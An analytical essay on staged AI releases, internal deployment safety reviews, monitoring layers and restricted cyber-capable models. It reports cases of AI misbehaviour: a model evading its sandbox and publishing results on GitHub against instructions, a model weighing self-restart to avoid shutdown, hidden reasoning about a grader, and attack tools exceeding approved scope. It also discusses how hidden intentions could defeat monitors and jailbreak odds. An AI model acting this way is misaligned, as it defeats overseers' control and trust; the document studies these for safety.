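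The tests may also have measured the wrong thing. On assessments of a model's inclinations alone, every version of Mythos Preview looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Anthropic attributes the additional risk to Mythos Preview's greater ability, which led staff to give it harder tasks and let it get past obstacles that would have stopped Opus 4.6. A model that takes reckless shortcuts half as often still does more damage overall if each shortcut does more than twice as much.

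Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside real working tools. A longer review would help, but the company's experience also supports expanding internal use in stages. It could give agentic access to twenty engineers, then two hundred, then everyone, and examine the monitoring records before each step. That would test the model on more varied work than a small testing group could provide, without exposing all of the company's systems on the first day.

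### A model that kept looking for a way out

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with an unreleased model designed to work on its own for long periods. The company had announced about two months earlier that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's July 2026 post, described in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, the model often looked for a way around its sandbox when blocked, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one case, it found a way to post its results publicly on GitHub after staff had told it to report them only on the company's internal Slack.

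OpenAI paused internal access to the model and later restored it on a limited basis. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI made three changes before restoring access. It added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, since steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. It built tests from the incidents, and it trained the model further to keep following its instructions over long tasks. The case shows that a developer can withdraw a valuable model from its own staff, even when this sets back its research somewhat. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon considered that a good sign for safety.

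thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, also credits the company for the pause and for its candour, but doubts the remedy. If a model will circumvent restrictions whenever that helps it finish a task, fixing one route at a time leaves the tendency in place, and a more capable model will find routes that the monitors miss. OpenAI could test this objection. It could divide the known incidents into two groups, train the model on one group, and see how it behaves in situations like those in the other. If it respected the limits only in familiar situations, thezvi would be right that the company had patched the symptoms.

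Monitoring also produces cases that are hard to classify. Inc. Russia describes a later incident in which an OpenAI model working as a research assistant read on Slack that an update might shut down its running copy. It considered scheduling a task outside its environment to restart itself, but instead saved notes for a handover and warned the researcher. Marcus Williams, the OpenAI researcher who reported the episode, did not think it counted as misalignment yet, but he thought such planning could make other incidents worse. Requiring a pause whenever a model thought about its own shutdown would have stopped this one even though it behaved acceptably, but monitoring only its actions would have given no warning.

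### Three stages and four layers

In its November post, OpenAI places internal use between research and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. At each stage the company combines four layers of protection: the model's own alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. How much it relies on each layer changes as the model gains access to more of the world.

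| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox with no live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, where staff connect it to them | Alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect to it | Alignment and system-level controls |

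In research, OpenAI does not yet know how far it can trust the model, so it tries to avoid relying on trust. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a further barrier separates its work from the underlying computer, and the whole cluster of machines has no internet connection. OpenAI regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to test whether the barriers can contain models that capable. Because of the Hugging Face incident, the company decided not to depend on sandboxing alone. It has since built a system called Control Room, which can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. This can shorten an incident only if someone notices it and gives the order.

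A model in a sealed sandbox is of little use to an engineer who needs it to read messages and change code. When staff start to use it, OpenAI opens some of the barriers and relies more on the model's alignment and on safeguards against data leaks and attempts to get round security restrictions. This is the riskiest point in the scheme, because most of the evidence for alignment comes from the sandbox the model is about to leave. Anthropic's 24-hour review failed at this point, when long sessions on connected computers revealed behaviour that had not appeared in its tests.

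Several layers of safeguards protect much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a monitor and a blocking safeguard each miss one harmful action in ten. If the misses are unrelated, only one harmful action in a hundred gets past both, but if both miss the same disguised actions, one in ten still does. Alignment tests and monitoring are especially likely to fail together, since a model that hides its intentions could get past both.

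OpenAI therefore measures "monitorability", or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves this out. However, in a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview was considering how a grader would score its work without mentioning this in its written reasoning. It found this by examining the model's internal activity, a method that does not depend on what the model writes and so could serve as a more independent layer of monitoring.

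### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a waiting period to limit how soon a new model can start work on its successor, which safety reviews and monitors do not do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He thinks it is dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement, and that this may soon become possible.

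When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its own rule bars it from using the model for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) explains the rule in an otherwise hostile account. Anthropic may later lengthen the period, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod that keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away. It gives people time to study each model before it contributes to the next.

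A fixed wait lengthens a short development cycle by a larger proportion than a long one. Suppose a company needs 120 days of work to turn one model into the next. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12 per cent and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. If AI later cuts the work to 20 days, the same waits lengthen the cycle by 70 and 450 per cent. If each new model has to help build the next, the company can't produce more than about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait or four with a 90-day wait, however fast the work becomes. Anthropic's rule therefore has little effect at present, especially as its staff and older models can keep working during the wait.

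How much the developer learns in two weeks depends on what staff do with the model. Monitored use on real work revealed the problems with Mythos Preview, and at an AI company much of that work is the research that the rule forbids. Two weeks of light use on other tasks might produce few of the long, complicated sessions in which problems appear. The exemption for safety work helps, because safety researchers also run experiments and write code, but it gives the model access to some of the company's most sensitive projects in its first days.

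Anthropic also decides for itself what the exemption covers. Suppose a new model writes a tool that shows researchers what happens inside a neural network. They could use it to look for hidden goals, which is safety work, or to find out why a training run is going badly, which helps them build a more capable model. The company must also decide whether a model advances the frontier. It could easily make each decision in good faith, but outsiders would find it hard to check, and the pressure to decide in its own favour will be greatest when a competitor is ahead.

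In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that giving the decision to an agency would make the regulator a single point of failure, and that rules for large laboratories let established companies write the terms. Anthropic could make a more modest improvement by logging every project that uses a new model during the 14 days, with the reason for each exemption, and letting METR's evaluators compare a sample of those reasons with what the model did.

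## What can be staged in an external release

Anthropic's waiting period holds back one use of a model until a set date. Besides setting a date, a developer releasing a model to outsiders can offer a smaller version, admit fewer people, leave out some tools, forbid some uses, limit each customer's usage, or stop customers from changing the model. A release is staged if the developer relaxes at least one of these restrictions in steps.

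### Six things a developer can widen

| What widens | Example with Heron | Mainly protects against | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | A small version in March, the full one in September | Misuse that only the stronger version makes practical | Yes if the developer hosts the model, no once others have the weights |
| Who has access | Twenty vetted firms, then any business, then the public | Misuse by people with bad intentions | Yes for a hosted model, by closing accounts |
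| Features and tools | Text answers, then a browser, then a terminal | Misaligned actions and errors that take effect before anyone checks them | Yes for tools the developer supplies, but past actions remain |
| Permitted uses | Summarising claims, then approving payments | Misuse and error in sensitive work | Yes, if the developer can detect forbidden uses |
| Volume of use | 100 requests a day, then 10,000 | Mass-produced fraud or spam, and errors in large numbers | Yes, at once |
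| Ability to modify | No changes, then supervised further training, then the weights | Removal of safeguards | Yes for training on the developer's computers, no for the weights |

These limits have different weaknesses. A cap of 100 requests a day would hinder a fraudster who needs 10,000 letters, but it would not stop someone who needs one dangerous answer. Withholding the terminal does little if customers can connect Heron to their own terminals through the API. Vetting can also fail because, as Solaiman points out, approved users can share their passwords or screens.

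Limits on permitted uses need both rules and a way to enforce them. When OpenAI released GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API, it treated some uses as generally safe (such as extracting keywords), banned others (such as spam) and judged the rest case by case (such as social media posts), according to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). An outside company could build a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions by placing sample questions and refusals before the user's input. Because every request passed through OpenAI's computers, OpenAI could in theory notice if the company later dropped the restriction.

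A developer can also set each limit separately for each group of users. For example, it could release Heron to the public without a terminal while twenty vetted firms keep the terminal and a higher volume limit.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

The stages of the first well-known staged release differed only in model size. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had learnt to predict the next word from eight million web pages, and it could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It first published a version with 124 million parameters, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full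 model in November.

OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many organisations published such a model at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, describes the intervals between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions privately with research partners.

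Four research organisations studied the models. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed the text. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist might, so the result reflects a human and a model working together. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four extremist ideologies and showed that it could then produce propaganda for them. The University of Oregon examined GPT-2's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise the model's text after the model had been trained further.

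Machine-written text turned out to be hard to detect. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company thought a detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate in real use. A detector that was right about 95 per cent of human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000 in every million, compared with 1,000 at 99.9 per cent.

By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the public had only the three smaller versions and OpenAI could not see what people did with them on their own computers. OpenAI was also reassured by Cornell's later tests, in which people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the previous version's 6.72. But the 355-million-parameter version had scored 6.07, so the biggest measured increase came with the version OpenAI had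 already released in August.

It is hard to tell what result would have stopped the schedule. In August, in the post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that the research had made it generally more cautious. It added that a partner's finding or evidence of misuse could change its plan for the full model, but did not say how serious either would have to be. By then, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers had published larger language models by November, and OpenAI completed its schedule partly to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

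OpenAI's example influenced some other developers. Hugging Face chose not to release its large GPT-2 model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of a similar system called Grover. But OpenAI had no way to make its other competitors wait.

### Was the danger overstated?

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised the complaints of many language researchers that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. In a tweet quoted by IEEE Spectrum, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton called the technology unremarkable.

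Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, found none of OpenAI's samples good enough for direct misuse. In its showcase story about a newly discovered herd of unicorns, for example, the animals' name suggests a single horn, but the next sentence gives them four. Zhang also argued that secrecy is the wrong defence against technologies that deceive, because they lose most of their power once people know about them. He said society had survived Photoshop because everyone knew that photographs could be altered. If OpenAI wanted a delay, he thought it should commit to a release date.

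The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been easier to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Cornell's figures suggest another problem with Zhang's defence, since people already doubted some genuine newspaper articles and would reject more true reports along with the false ones if they became more suspicious of all text. Awareness also does little against large amounts of spam, which take up people's time even if they believe none of it.

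The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised how OpenAI had withheld the model but took no position on whether it should have done so. It objected that OpenAI had given journalists access before researchers and published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure, in which a security researcher keeps a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. EFF argued that nobody could fix society's vulnerability to fake news in a few months, so no period of secrecy would reduce the risk.

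This criticism is the more damaging one because it would apply even if GPT-2 had been dangerous. A delay helps only if someone can use it to reduce the harm. The suspicion of hype has also lasted. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in 2026, Marcus called it a routine of "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. The Decoder, however, pointed to thousands of software vulnerabilities as real evidence of danger this time. Unlike fake news, such flaws can be repaired by the software's makers during the delay.

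### Lending a tool instead of publishing it

Shevlane thought that model size was the wrong thing to control in GPT-2's release. Smaller models are worse at everything, so holding back the larger ones denied people useful abilities along with harmful ones. He calls this selective disclosure of information and argues that it cannot work well for a technology with both good and bad uses, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it however they like.

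His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were often offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot therefore worked only for people who found a substitute online, and they got all of it, including the offensive replies.

Structured access avoids this problem by treating a model as a tool that the developer can lend. It requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what and how much. They can be technical, such as a filter, or procedural, such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round the use controls by retraining the model or building their own copy. Similarly, a laboratory that prints DNA to order screens each order and keeps the machine. The developer can still allow some changes, for example by checking a customer's data and then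 training the model on it.

An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives developers power over everyone else, because they decide who gets which capability and have a commercial interest in those decisions. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. Wide availability may not help people with less power either, since an employee can't ask to use an AI surveillance system on their boss. These are good reasons to doubt that open release spreads power evenly, but they don't make a developer's own decisions accountable. Shevlane accepts that accountability would take a wider framework, such as government standards or an independent body that hosts many developers' models, and the objection stands until one exists.

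Solaiman's six levels of release put the same trade-off on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The level of release also affects who can examine a model. Outsiders can learn more about a model through an API than by typing questions into a hosted version, and more still by downloading it. Solaiman found that developers had closed or limited more of their language models since GPT-2, especially large companies with powerful models.

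One weakness of the scale is that it mixes how access changes over time ("staged") with what people have at a given moment ("downloadable"). Solaiman classifies GPT-2 as a staged release but notes that it might count as downloadable today. Two models with API access can also carry very different risks if one only writes text and the other can run commands and make payments. Solaiman acknowledges that the scale does not capture every detail of a release. The scale works best for comparing what outsiders can inspect, but a developer planning a rollout needs to consider all six limits in the table.

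### Learning by contact with real systems

OpenAI later adopted a broader policy, which it calls iterative deployment, of releasing a series of increasingly capable systems to the public. Its premise is that society learns about AI through contact with real systems. A staged release widens access to one model or family of models, whereas iterative deployment treats each public model as preparation for the next. On this view, the most dangerous approach is to work in secret for years and then release a very capable model. Zhang's argument about Photoshop has the same premise, though he used it to argue against withholding GPT-2.

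Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) recommends a more cautious version called responsible iteration. Developers would first deploy a frontier model in limited, experimental settings, study its effects, and adapt the wider deployment to what they learn. They would also document each round and share the results with governments where the law requires it. The guidance calls this practice "emerging and less-explored" and offers little evidence of how well it works.

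The strongest objection is that people learn from contact only about harms that they can see, trace to a cause and recover from. Suppose fraudsters use Heron to write false insurance claims. The insurer may notice more fraud without knowing that AI is involved, while the developer sees requests for accident descriptions without knowing that the accidents never happened. Neither learns much unless they compare records. Solaiman warns that it can be difficult to trace harm back to a particular system. The people harmed, such as customers whose premiums rise, may also have had no part in the decision to release the model. Some harms are too severe to learn from in this way, as Google DeepMind concedes.

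### When the last step is open weights

All of these approaches are hardest to apply when a staged release ends with the developer publishing the weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and the developer loses control over access, tools, uses, volume and modification all at once. It cannot take the model back if a later discovery makes it more dangerous. Shevlane notes that a technology's effects can depend on changes after its release, such as the arrival of other technologies that work with it.

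The last step, publishing the weights, can also happen earlier than planned. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later. Restricting downloads to approved researchers is a weak barrier because any of them can pass on a copy. A developer that plans to publish in six months should therefore ask, before allowing the first download, whether it could accept the weights becoming public that week.

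Staging can still give others time to prepare. Suppose the developer of Heron announces in January that it will publish the weights in October. Banks could use those months to strengthen their identity checks, and software makers could use the hosted model to find and fix flaws in their own code. The time available also depends on competitors. If another company publishes an equally capable model in June, banks and software makers will have had five months to prepare instead of nine.

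Staging can also help a developer learn what a model can do, but neither of the usual methods tests what the public will eventually have. Smaller versions may lack the dangerous ability altogether. GPT-2's smaller versions gave OpenAI some idea of how the credibility of its text rose with size, but that trend can't rule out an ability that appears only in the largest model. A hosted version of the full model has the same abilities as the downloadable one, but it also has filters and monitoring that downloaders can leave out. To learn what an unrestricted Heron can do, the developer would have to let trusted testers retrain the full model, as the Middlebury researchers did when they trained GPT-2 on extremist texts, and try to remove its safeguards. The developer could host that work itself to reduce the risk of a leak.

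The choice of testers affects the feedback a developer gets. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends auditing models during a staged release and having a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Auditors the developer selects may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. A board would also probably include users the developer had not thought of, such as a small charity or a hospital.

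Whatever the earlier steps show, developers still base the final decision to publish on a forecast of what millions of people could do with the model over the following years.

### Does staging add anything to good testing?

Some people who follow AI developers' safety practices doubt that staging matters much for models that stay behind an API. They argue that most new models are only slightly more capable than the ones before, so releasing them all at once causes little shock. If a developer also tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for what the tests miss, protects the model against attempts to trick it and monitors its use, a slow release should add almost no safety. On this view, a developer with limited staff should improve its tests before it designs a more elaborate rollout.

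The argument is sound if its conditions hold. A minor update to Heron that no tester can distinguish from the previous version hardly needs four stages. But a developer does not always know in advance whether an improvement will be small, as Anthropic found when Mythos Preview advanced unusually far in training. Developers also seldom do all the other things well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) concludes that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

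Staging is therefore most useful to the developers least able to take advantage of it. A company with poor tests has the most to learn from a narrow first release, but if its monitoring is also poor, it may watch twenty firms use Heron for a month, notice nothing and open access to everyone. The sceptics suggest a partial solution, in which the developer first releases a frontier model without further training or powerful agent software, or limits those features at each step to trusted users and no more others than it can monitor closely.

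## Early access for vetted users

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used trusted access, which limits a capability to vetted users, mainly for cybersecurity. A model that can help defenders find and repair flaws can also help attackers exploit them. A filter that examines only the request can't reliably tell the two groups apart, because a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, asks a model for much the same things as a criminal does. OpenAI announced a system of trusted partners for security work in December 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, and both companies built larger programmes over the following year.

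### What approval changes

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the three tiers into which Anthropic has sorted applicants for looser cyber restrictions since 6 October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and investigating break-ins. Security teams that protect their own organisation's systems can apply, as can open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws, and Anthropic aims to reply within days. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Its reviews may take weeks, and individual researchers can't apply. Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and lets a small group test power grids, flight systems and similar targets. The US government takes part in each review for this tier.

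Approved users accept terms of use and give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps records of their sessions to look for misuse, although some organisations whose agreements bar it from storing any data may keep those agreements for now. It also blocks certain actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware, even for red teams. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how its programme, Daybreak, combines identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and signed legal statements. Since 1 September, individual Daybreak users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that prevents anyone from logging in with a stolen password alone.

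In return, the developer relaxes its safeguards, and OpenAI's two tiers do this in different ways. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but keeps the model's trained refusals. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less. OpenAI tested both models on advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its filters and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. Sol's trained refusals block nearly all such requests even without the filters, so removing the filters gives an approved user almost nothing for this kind of work. Daybreak Blue is mainly for tasks the test did not cover, such as reviewing code and checking patches.

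Anthropic tested its own access tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multi-step attacks five times each. Without special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts on the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the tier for defenders, they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

Even when a user has been vetted, the model may exceed its instructions, for example by attacking a server next to the one the user has permission to attack. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6-Cyber left services outside the approved scope alone in 94.49 per cent of runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, did so in 99.93 per cent. Even the newer model's rate of seven violations in 10,000 runs could be too high for a model that works for hours without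 supervision.

The developer can stop further use by closing the account, but the user keeps every flaw and working attack that the model has already found. With logs, the developer can work out what a dishonest user took and warn the makers of the affected software.

### Restricted releases from April to November

Anthropic began the largest of these programmes on 7 April 2026. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that would use it defensively, including Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and had no plans to release it to the public. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, did not require the restriction. On 2 June, Anthropic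 added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Later that month, it released a model of the same class for general use. Anthropic's public models have safeguards that block most cyber work, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September but held back its strongest cyber functions. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company rated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had, for example, broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer. OpenAI had paused some work on Astra over the summer to strengthen the safeguards. It then gave a small group of testers advanced cyber access and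 planned to extend it to Daybreak Blue users.

On 5 November, OpenAI gave selected Daybreak Red customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rates as Critical. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the restriction to fears that the model could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands.

| Start (2026) | Model | Who could use its strongest cyber functions | What the public could use |
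|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, rising to about 200 in June | No version of this model |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber, updated version | About 30 partners | OpenAI's general models |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved Daybreak Red customers | GPT-5.6 Sol with filters |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | A small group of testers, then Daybreak Blue | Astra with cyber safeguards |
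| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Astra with cyber safeguards |

Restricting a whole model has different drawbacks from restricting some of its uses. Under Glasswing, ordinary programmers could not use Mythos Preview at all. They can use Astra, but its safeguards have to recognise dangerous work among a huge number of harmless requests. OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious link to security. If a monitor flags a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a flagged task running through the API stops.

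### Why a head start might favour defenders

Glasswing and Daybreak both depend on an argument about time. If defenders get a powerful model some months before attackers do, they can repair the flaws it finds before anyone exploits them. The argument has four premises:

- Defenders gain more from a head start than attackers do.
- Defenders can find flaws, repair them and install the repairs in time.
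- Access does not leak.
- No rival or open-weight model arrives first.

The argument for giving defenders early access is that exploiting a flaw is usually quicker than repairing it. A defender has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, test it and persuade thousands of organisations to install it, while an attacker needs only one method that works. If both got the model on the same day, the attacker would usually finish first.

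Anthropic's tests show how quickly a capable model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The company gave each model 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs programs on web pages, with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of the 250 attempts, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) points out that each attempt began with a crash someone had already found, that Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's other defences, and that no one outside the company has repeated the test. But attackers often start with a known flaw too, since every published patch gives them one.

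One objection to giving defenders a head start is that they must find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. If software contains an almost unlimited number of flaws, defenders could repair thousands and attackers would still find others. The head start helps only if both sides tend to find the same flaws.

There is some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. By 2 November Anthropic had listed 7,349 open-source findings in its public ledger and marked more than 1,650 of them, about 22 per cent, as duplicates. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the duplicates as a sign of failure, because others may have found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But the duplicates also give some support to the head-start argument. If independent searchers keep finding the same flaws, repairing one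 probably stops attackers from using it too. However, some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic reported twice, and the ledger does not cover what criminals have found.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, also doubts that the discoveries were dangerous. Its researcher Patrick Garrity traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This could be because the flaws were trivial, or because defenders repaired the serious ones before attackers noticed them. A researcher could test which explanation is right by comparing the flaws Anthropic found with others of the same severity and age.

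### What defenders had repaired by November

Defenders found flaws much faster than they repaired them. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software by October. Reviewers have rated more than 33,000 of these flaws as high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that developers had released just over 9,300 patches. If each patch repairs one flaw, developers had repaired about 7 per cent of the total, or about 28 per cent of the high and critical flaws if all the patches went to those.

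These figures come from only 33 organisations. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. A larger total would not necessarily mean that a larger share of flaws had been fixed, because the organisations missing from the figures have unfixed flaws as well as fixed ones.

The record for open-source software, which outsiders can check more easily, looks worse. Anthropic's ledger listed 37,966 findings on 2 November and marked 217 as fixed, which VulnCheck calls a "staggering failure". That comparison is too harsh, because maintainers can't repair flaws they haven't been told about. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic had confirmed 5,276 unique flaws and had not yet reported 193 of them. Maintainers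 had fixed 217 of the roughly 5,080 reported flaws, or 4 per cent. The ledger probably misses some repairs too, since Anthropic updates it rarely and Garrity traced twice as many catalogue entries. Even so, it recorded only 15 more fixes between early September and early November, while findings grew by almost 12,000.

People who can check the findings are the scarcest resource. By 8 October Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws by hand, and it said it was "bottlenecked" on human capacity. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once, which moves the checking to volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of Anthropic's published reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six had low severity. Curl may be an unusually hard target, because experts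 have examined it for years.

Defenders who work through flaws in the order of the model's own severity ratings can also spend their first days on problems that could wait. Mythos Preview rated eight of 27 published flaws as critical, but only one kept that rating after review. In one case, it described an attacker taking control of other customers' work, but the maintainers rated the flaw as low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal password.

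OpenAI tries to reduce this burden by supplying patches with its reports. In June, it announced in *Daybreak* (2026) that it wanted to move from finding flaws to automating repairs. With GPT-6 Cyber, it found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. The model also produced working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack* adds that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown.

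Reports conflict on how many of these flaws have been repaired. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a CyberScoop report that the owners had patched all of them. ETV Bharat reports in more detail that Mozilla had begun to include fixes, that OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and that other repairs were under way. ETV Bharat's account is more likely to be right, because maintainers are unlikely to review and accept hundreds of kernel changes within days. A proposed patch also protects people only after maintainers accept it and users install it, and none of these figures count installations.

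### Stolen accounts and tricked models

The chance of a leak grows with the number of approved users. Suppose each organisation has a one in 1,000 chance each month of losing control of its access, through a stolen login or a dishonest employee. Over six months, the chance of at least one leak would be 26 per cent with 50 organisations and 70 per cent with 200. The monthly figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a programme that expands from dozens of organisations to thousands of people can't expect to prevent every leak. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals already take part in Daybreak.

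A leaked account does less damage than leaked weights because the thief has to use the model on the developer's computers. Through monitoring, the developer can notice if a bank's account starts attacking hospitals, and then close it. For its most sensitive tools, OpenAI also accepts connections only from approved internet addresses. These measures work better against an outsider with a stolen login than against an authorised employee who uses the model for his normal job but also copies a few useful attacks for himself.

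Once a version of the model is public, attackers may not need an approved account, because they can try to trick the public version into answering forbidden requests (a jailbreak). In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times with Astra would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. In practice, an attacker also has to get past the filters, and ten suspicious requests may draw attention to the account. A complete attack also usually takes many answers. The public version therefore gives attackers some of the capability, but using it takes more effort and risks discovery.

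### How soon others catch up

OpenAI, a rival developer, reached a similar market within eleven weeks of Glasswing's launch. On 22 June it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Defenders largely kept their head start because OpenAI also limited its model to vetted users, about 30 partners at the time according to CyberMaterial. Two developers can preserve a head start if both restrict access, although each additional programme gives attackers more accounts to steal.

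An open-weight model with the same abilities would end the head start that early access gives defenders, because nobody could vet its users or keep its safeguards in place. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If that gap also applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have had a comparable open-weight model at some point between early August and early November. The gap may be different for Mythos Preview, because it was an unusually large advance, which could make it harder to match, and because models differ in which cyber tasks they do well.

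As open-weight models improve, restrictions on closed models start to hurt defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that frontier models were frequently refusing many defenders' requests. By November some researchers were telling TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue left them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is valid for any task that an open-weight model already does well, because refusing it inconveniences the defender and barely slows the attacker. A developer could test the leading open-weight models every month, relax its refusals for the tasks they can do, and keep the restrictions on tasks that only its own model can do.

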